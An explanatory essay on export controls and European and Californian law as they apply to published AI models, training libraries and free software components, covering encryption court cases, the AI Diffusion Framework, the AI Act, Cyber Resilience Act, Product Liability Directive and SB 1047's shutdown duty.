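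The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, as it stood in June 2026, still lists the software, gives 6 January 2023 as the date it becomes EAR99, and records no later amendment. The table also still lists an epoxy resin whose control was due to end in 2016, so the software's presence there doesn't suggest that its control is still in force. The American company could therefore probably now sell its program to the German firm without a licence. A sale to an embargoed country would still need one. The public version remains outside the rules.

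### Encryption in the 1990s

The export rules exclude published software, with two exceptions: some encryption software, and files that someone can load straight into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. The Commerce Department created both exceptions by regulation, so it could try to add a third for AI models or training code. The encryption dispute gives some idea of how courts might respond.

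In the early 1990s the State Department classified strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export only weakened versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, so a computer testing a million a second could try them all in less than thirteen days. With a 128-bit key, the same search would take 2^88 times as long.

In November 1996 the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list but did not extend the exclusion for published software to it. The guidance on published software in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still did not apply to the transferred encryption software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still gives the official reason, which is that the government controls these programs for their "functional capacity to encrypt information",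 not for any ideas they convey.

The rules did not cover printed books containing the same source code, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of PGP, a program for encrypting email, and rebuilt it there. The restriction created a lot of tedious work for them but did not keep the program in the United States.

Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish it. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein, two to one. It held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication) and that they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The court then agreed to rehear the case before more judges,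 so the panel's ruling no longer counted as precedent. The government changed the rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter freely but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained the code. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court accepted that national security might outweigh this protection, and returned the case to the lower court because the export rules had changed.

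Under the new rules of January 2000, people could publish encryption source code if they told the government where to find it or sent a copy. This notice gave officials no power to stop publication. BXA, as the bureau was then called, required it only for the first export, and people who later used the code had nothing to file. The bureau narrowed the requirement in 2021. As the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains, public source code that uses standard, publicly available methods now needs no notice.

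Neither appeals court considered trained AI models. The Sixth Circuit relied on the fact that programmers read source code, but nobody learns much by reading billions of weights. A court might decide that weights are more like a machine than a text, although researchers could reply that they publish weights so that others can study them. Training libraries such as verl are ordinary source code, and a rule requiring an export licence to publish them would raise almost the same objection that Bernstein made.

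### The AI Diffusion Framework

The first American export control on model weights did not apply to published weights. The Commerce Department issued this rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences to export advanced chips to much of the world, and to export the weights of some closed models, those whose weights are not published.

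The export control covered a closed model only if training it had taken at least 10^26 operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, closed models above that threshold were still excluded if they were less powerful than the most advanced open ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries also had a licence exception, which did not extend to countries under an arms embargo.

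A common rule of thumb estimates the training operations of a language model as six times the number of parameters it uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. The base model of DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so the framework would not have covered the model even if an American company had trained it and kept the weights secret.

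The threshold would also have become outdated quickly. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a result that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. These are closed models, the kind the framework was meant to control.

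The exclusion for weaker closed models was reasonable, because restricting a model achieves little when a better one is free to download. But it meant that one developer could lift the controls on another's model by publishing a stronger one. Presumably a Chinese company could have done this, and so influenced which American models needed a licence.

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework, most of whose requirements were due to apply two days later. The announcement stopped enforcement, but a year later GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the framework remained legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their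 transactions against the framework, partly because the government has five years to act on a violation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the framework on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the framework "has never been enforced". The repeal removed the control list's entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). As of December 2026, closed weights therefore have no entry of their own, though embargoes and other general restrictions can still apply. Published weights and training code remain outside the rules, as they were under the framework.

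### New controls on chips, and bills in Congress

The rest of the November rule is mainly about chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent time on restricted chips in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

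The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H800 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is equal to about 760 of these chips. The 512 H800s that trained R1-Zero from its base model would have been under the limit. DeepSeek trained the base model itself on 2,048, which would have exceeded it. A Chinese company that rents chips totalling less than the limit can run verl and vLLM on them without involving the bureau.

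Congress is considering controls on the models themselves. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If posting weights on a public website counts as a release, officials could refuse permission before anyone else has a copy. The developer could then challenge the refusal as a prior restraint, and a court would have to decide whether weights are speech.

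The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so any limit on publication would probably have to come from the regulator's power to block a model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability covered copies modified by strangers, a cautious company might stop publishing even though the law allowed it. All three proposals concern models, so the maintainers of a library such as verl could probably keep publishing as before.

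### Arguments over restricting publication

Export licences work for chips partly because the government can refuse the next shipment. It cannot stop the spread of public software this way, because anyone with a copy can make more. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

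Opponents of restriction also point out that American law does not bind most foreign authors. ByteDance published verl, and the best-known reproductions of R1's training all began with a Chinese base model, so an American ban on publishing training code would have left their main components available. The satellite-image control had the same weakness, because it restricted American exporters for three years without any agreement from the other Wassenaar countries to do the same.

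Export controls on a busy library could do more harm than good. If vLLM lost the exclusion and went on the control list, its maintainers might need a licence before showing source code to a foreign contributor, even one living in California. The project accepts about sixty-four changes a day and could not work that way. Foreign contributors would probably fork the last public version and continue without the Americans, which is the kind of move abroad that Scherer feared.

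Restricting publication would also hinder the people who find flaws. Oligo's researchers were able to discover that several inference servers shared a flaw because all the code was public. Attackers can read it too, but a restriction would mainly stop people who obey it. The government could give approved researchers private access, but someone would have to choose them, and an ordinary user like McMahon, who exposed the March attack on LiteLLM, would not have been chosen.

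The best argument for restriction is that even a short delay can be valuable. LiteLLM's three-week embargo on a security fix gave its customers time to upgrade. Similarly, a developer whose new model was unusually good at finding software flaws could give it to the maintainers of important libraries several months before publishing the weights. The maintainers could then repair some of the flaws before criminals had access to the model. The delay would achieve little if the maintainers lacked the time or money to make the repairs.

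A delay also loses value as other developers catch up. At a sixfold improvement each year, the computing needed to match a given model falls by more than half in six months. This supports a review lasting months but offers little support for a permanent ban.

Nobody can recall a copy after publication, so a restriction at that point is nearly pointless, but this is also a good reason to examine a model beforehand. Doing so is feasible for the weights of an expensive model, because one company holds them and makes a single decision to publish, and a regulator can easily identify that company.

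A library has no comparable moment for review, because its maintainers publish small changes all the time and few would look dangerous by themselves. The central formula of GRPO fits on one line, and DeepSeek's researchers had published it in a paper before anyone added it to a public library. The case for reviewing the first release of unusually capable weights is therefore much stronger than the case for licensing training code, although such a review would not cover a foreign developer who published first.

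Governments can also act on hosting sites and hardware after publication. Removing a model from Hugging Face would make it harder for casual users to find, as Civitai's ban probably did for models of real people, but a well-staffed company or intelligence service would already have a copy. Hardware is harder to copy than software. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take up about 671 gigabytes, so a user needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Serving millions of customers or training a successor takes far more chips, so chip controls can limit those activities even when the software is free. The controls do little about the smallest models trained on R1's answers, which run on an ordinary gaming computer.

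## European law on who answers for a free component

When a company builds software into a product, three European laws place most of the responsibility on that company and largely exempt people who give their code away. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices, and the Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products.

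Suppose Marta, a volunteer, publishes a free library that extracts text from PDF files. Without her knowledge, a company builds it into a hiring system that goes on sale in January 2028. Employers install one of its programs on their own servers to rank applicants, and applicants install another on their laptops to prepare and send their CVs.

In March, criminals discover that a specially prepared PDF makes the library run hidden code. One of them sends an employer a CV that lowers every other applicant's score, and Jonas loses a job he would otherwise have got. Another puts a malicious CV template on a website. Lena opens it in the applicants' program, and it deletes her family photographs.

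By then the relevant parts of all three laws will apply:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers' duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: new rules for products placed on the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software |
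| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties, including checks on components |

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for hiring software, which were due to begin in August 2026. The Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* lists as due by 9 December 2026. If a country misses that deadline, its residents could have to rely on the older rules for a while.

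### The AI Act: written agreements, except for free code

Under the AI Act, software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk, and the company that sells it under its own name is the "provider". Before the sale, the provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works and make sure that people can oversee it. The system must also keep logs and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. A provider that neglects these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if it is a small company.

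The company has these duties whoever wrote the code, so it may need its suppliers' help to fulfil them. *Article 25*, which the European Commission publishes online with the 2026 amendments, requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the suppliers will give. If the company had bought its PDF reader from a software firm, for example, the agreement might oblige the firm to share its test results and warn of new flaws.

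Marta needs no such agreement, because the rule exempts people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to provide common kinds of documentation, such as a summary of what a model can do. The exemption is sensible, since Marta does not know who uses her library and could easily delete it if the law imposed a burdensome duty on her. The company therefore has no right to her help, but it can at least read her code, which a commercial supplier might keep secret.

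The exemption may also penalise authors who try to control how people use their work. If Marta's licence banned military uses, it would probably no longer count as free and open source. She could then need a written agreement with a hiring company, even though she didn't object to its use of her work.

Article 25 also covers people who change a system's purpose. An employer that adapts an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then supply technical documentation, access for testing and information about known failures. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A cautious company will presumably put this in its terms, leaving the employer with a provider's duties but not the documents needed to fulfil them.

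### General-purpose models and the people who modify them

The hiring company might also use a free language model to summarise CVs. The exemption for free components does not cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Read literally, Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement between the model's maker and the company, even if the company simply downloaded the weights. The maker of a popular model cannot negotiate separately with thousands of users, so it would probably have to publish standard terms. The Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary ones.

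Other provisions require makers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, inform the developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists an exemption from the first two duties for openly licensed models with public weights, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". The copyright and training-data duties still apply, as inno3's *Open Source and AI* points out. The exemption fits awkwardly with Article 25, because the maker of a free model need not inform downstream developers in general but apparently must agree what information to give those who build high-risk systems.

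Someone who changes a general-purpose model enough to materially affect its abilities or risks becomes the provider of the new version. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the Commission judges this by whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

That is a high threshold. The base model of DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, and a third of that is 1.1 × 10^24. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero occupied 512 chips for about 198 hours. If every chip had run at its full speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the total would have been

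512 × 989 trillion × 198 × 3,600 ≈ 3.6 × 10^23,

or about 11% of the original computing. Had an outside company done this training, it would have made the model far better at mathematics and still fallen well below the threshold.

The test is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of people who make small adjustments from having to write documentation. But it measures the computing used, and the reproductions of R1 showed that a good method can achieve a lot with little computing. This weakness matters less for a hiring system, because the company that sells the finished system is responsible for it no matter how many people modified the model. It matters more for a modified model that strangers download and use privately.

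### The Cyber Resilience Act: checking components and reporting flaws

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to software and devices that companies supply commercially. Under the act, the company that markets a product is its "manufacturer". The act generally excludes services that run only on a website. If employers and applicants used the hiring system only through a browser, the act would ordinarily not apply, although another European law covers the security of larger cloud companies. If the system had an app, the act could also cover the servers the app needs to work, provided the manufacturer is responsible for their software. The act could therefore cover a flaw at a company with an app but not the same flaw at a competitor without one.

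Marta has no duties under the act because she does not make money from the library. She can publish regular releases and accept donations without becoming a manufacturer, as long as she does not seek a profit. Contributions of code or money from a company do not change that. PyPI does not become a distributor just by hosting her files.

The hiring company must exercise "due diligence" so that third-party components do not compromise its product. The act suggests checks such as seeing whether a library gets regular security updates, searching public databases for known flaws, or running extra security tests. Only the tests would have found an unreported flaw. A search of vulnerability databases would also have missed the redis-py bug before ChatGPT's 2023 leak, because the database entry came later. A company could reasonably do everything on the list and still sell the faulty program.

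The duties after the sale are more demanding. Once the company finds the flaw, it must tell Marta and fix its own product without delay. If it writes a fix for her library, it must share the code with her. OpenAI did this voluntarily when it sent a patch to redis-py's maintainers. The company must handle flaws in the whole product, including Marta's part, for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. If Marta stops maintaining the library in 2029, the company has to maintain its own copy or replace the library.

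The company must also keep a bill of materials, but this only has to cover top-level dependencies. The company would have to list Marta's library if it had chosen the library directly, but could omit it if the library came as a dependency of another component. The duty to check third-party components is not limited to top-level dependencies, so the company may have to examine libraries that it does not have to list.

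Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that criminals are exploiting, even in products they sold years ago. If the hiring company learns of the attacks at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it has a repair ready on 10 March, its final report is due by 24 March. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The company must also inform affected users.

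In *Cyber Resilience Act*, written for a French free-software website, Fermigier (2026) adds that a company need not report an exploited flaw in a dependency if its own product never reaches the faulty code. This exemption avoids much unnecessary paperwork, but the company has to establish within a day whether its product reaches that code. When the reporting system opened, staff also had to type each report by hand into about twenty fields.

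### Foundations, and companies with a free edition

The act gives lighter duties to "open-source software stewards", organisations that support free software without selling it. A steward must be a legal person, such as a foundation, and must provide lasting support for free software intended for commercial use. Marta is a private individual, so she cannot be a steward, but a foundation that took over her library could.

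Stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report exploited flaws in software they help develop, and severe incidents affecting the computer systems they provide for its development. They cannot be fined for breaking these rules. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, their reporting duties begin on 11 December 2027, more than a year after those of manufacturers.

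The distinction is harder to draw for a company that gives away one edition of its software and sells another. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to prevent one company from being both. Fermigier points out that the French text rules out only the manufacturer of the same product. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 goes further and lets a company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free one. But the guidance is not binding, and both language versions of the law have equal force.

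LiteLLM's owner offers a free and an enterprise edition, and its reporting duties depend on whether it is the manufacturer or only the steward of a given version. The library was attacked twice in 2026. The March attack came before manufacturers' reporting duties began, but the malicious version 1.107.0 appeared on 21 October, forty days after they began. An attack that runs malicious code on users' machines counts as a severe incident, so if the company supplied version 1.107.0 in Europe as a manufacturer, it had 24 hours from learning of the attack to warn the authorities. If it was only the steward of that version, its duty to report had not yet begun, although the harm to a user whose passwords were stolen would be the same.

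### The Product Liability Directive: what a manufacturer controls

Neither of these acts would compensate Lena for her photographs. She would rely on the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. The directive, reproduced on the legal website Lexaris, treats software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. It would therefore cover a hiring website, which the Cyber Resilience Act would not. It also makes the provider of an AI system a manufacturer.

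The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its author develops or supplies non-commercially. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. Marta collects no data and charges nothing, so Lena cannot claim against her under these rules. But once the company builds Marta's library into a commercial product, it is liable for the library's defects as if it had written the code.

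Lena must prove that the program was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, so the company's diligent checks under the Cyber Resilience Act are no defence in themselves. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the program was defective or that the defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In some countries the company could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge available at the time, but that would be hard to prove when the code was public and criminals had found the flaw.

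The directive relies on the idea of the "manufacturer's control". A component is within that control if the manufacturer installs it or allows somebody else to. The manufacturer keeps control after the sale if it can supply software updates, directly or through others. The hiring company chose Marta's library and could send updates, so it had control in this sense even though it had no authority over what she wrote.

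A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but this defence fails if the defect comes from a software update within its control. If the applicants' program had automatically fetched a sabotaged version of the library, the company could not escape liability by blaming the stranger who published it. Companies that left LiteLLM unpinned during either of the 2026 attacks took a similar risk, though the new liability rules did not yet apply. If an employer replaced the library without permission, the company would have a better argument that it had lost control, although its ability to send updates would count against it.

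The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the maker of a defective component can also be liable. If the company had bought the PDF reader, Lena could have sued either business, and the company might have recovered the money from its supplier. A small software supplier can protect itself if the company waives that right of recovery in their contract. Scherer's comparison with car parts works for a purchased reader but not for Marta's library, because the company has nobody to share the compensation with.

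Jonas is in a much worse position than Lena. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Neither discrimination nor a purely financial loss, such as a lost salary, is enough by itself. The AI Act lets Jonas complain to an authority and ask the employer to explain how the system affected the decision, but it does not give him compensation. For that, he would have to use national law or, if the facts fitted, the rules on discrimination or data protection.

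A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove claims based on fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. A bad hiring system usually harms people by making them lose a job, so the European law with the clearest rule on free components does little to help them.

### How far each participant can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see who else is involved. A company may know its direct suppliers but not their suppliers, or what its customers' customers do with the product. Marta cannot see the hiring company, which can see her but may know nothing about whoever wrote the decompression code her library needs.

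The European rules work fairly well for Lena because she only needs to identify the company whose name is on the program. They also help the authorities, who under the Cyber Resilience Act can ask a business who supplied it with a product and, where it has the information, which businesses it supplied. These records cover commercial sales, so they don't include Marta, who sold nothing. The rules help the company itself less, because the minimum bill of materials covers only the first level of dependencies, which is often as far as the company could already see.

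European law also gives Marta little more information about how her library is used. The company will tell her if it finds a flaw, but nobody has to tell her that her library is being used to help reject job applicants. If she objects to that use, as Joseph Redmon objected to military uses of YOLO, the law gives her no right to stop it.

David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source and universities for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many did not think the questions in ethical guidelines were theirs to answer, and often left them to whoever came before or after them in the chain. Dividing software into modules encouraged this, because it lets people work on one part without thinking about the rest.

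Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish how common this attitude is, but the European laws are a useful response to it. An engineer at the hiring company can no longer dismiss a flaw as the library author's problem, though Marta can still legally leave everything to the next person. That is fair for the security of a product she has never seen, but less satisfactory for things only she knows, such as the languages in which her library often misreads names. Widder and Nafus argue that accountability should be based on what people can actually know and do from where they work. A short published list of known failures would fit that idea, but the law does not require Marta to provide one.

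### Unpaid authors, small companies and uninsured losses

Maintainers feared a worse outcome when the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022. Fermigier credits the final text and the guidance with sparing individual contributors and projects that make no money, but still asks who will pay the maintainers. According to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), a manufacturer that traces a flaw to a free component may contact its maintainers for information and help. If 1,000 companies used Marta's library and each sent one question that took ten minutes to answer, she would need about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. She would be free to ignore the questions, but a conscientious volunteer would probably answer them.

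Marta might reasonably want to charge for this help. But if she charges more than her costs for technical support, the library can become a commercial product and she can become its manufacturer, with duties that last for years. Open Source For You reports that the guidance also treats paid enterprise editions as commercial, but not voluntary donations, sponsorship or public funding. The exemption therefore protects maintainers best when they earn little or nothing from their work.

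Companies could jointly pay a foundation to maintain the libraries they share. The European Commission also plans an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to support important dependencies, according to its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*. Either would probably improve security more than a thousand separate questionnaires. The Cyber Resilience Act also allows voluntary schemes in which somebody assesses a free library once and every manufacturer can use the result, but none existed when Fermigier wrote in September 2026.

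Brown (2023) warned in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that a small business selling directly to customers may lack the power or access to deal with every risk in its product. The chatbot company with ninety-five libraries is a good example. The Cyber Resilience Act makes only modest allowances for small companies. For instance, it exempts small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still meet it.

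Still, somebody has to bear the loss, and it would be worse to put it on Lena, who could not have chosen a safer library, or on Marta, who did not know the product existed. The company earned money from the system and could have used fewer libraries, tested the important ones, bought insurance or paid for a supported component with a contract. These are good reasons to hold it responsible even for a flaw it could not realistically have found, provided that a small company can afford the insurance.

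The arrangement fails if the company goes bankrupt without insurance. Lena then has a valid claim against a business that cannot pay, and the directive deliberately exempts Marta, the only other person she could have sued. The directive lets countries use compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them to. Making Marta liable would not solve the problem, because few volunteers could pay a large claim, and many would stop publishing.

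### California's shutdown duty

In 2024, California's legislature tried to place responsibility further upstream with SB 1047, a bill that would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to ensure they could shut it down promptly and completely.

This caused a problem for developers who publish weights. An early draft defined a shutdown to include every copy of the model and everything derived from it, which would have made publication almost impossible because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. After objections, the legislature limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A company that published its weights would then have had to be able to shut down the model on its own servers, but not copies elsewhere, so the duty would have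 done little about a dangerous model once it was public.

SB 1047 would also have treated people who modified a model as its developer if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That number of operations is close to a third of the bill's main threshold. The Commission chose a similar proportion, but its threshold depends on the size of the original model, while California's was fixed.

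Another provision would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer used to train or run a covered model. This was a more practical way to stop some copies, since a data centre's owner can cut the power without knowing who wrote the software. It would not have affected clusters outside California's jurisdiction or a company's own hardware.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by cost and size, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. The AI Act's rules for hiring software avoid that objection because they apply to a small ranking program as well as a huge language model. The rules do not address a model that is dangerous in private hands, which was SB 1047's main concern. California's next law on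 advanced models, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no shutdown requirement.
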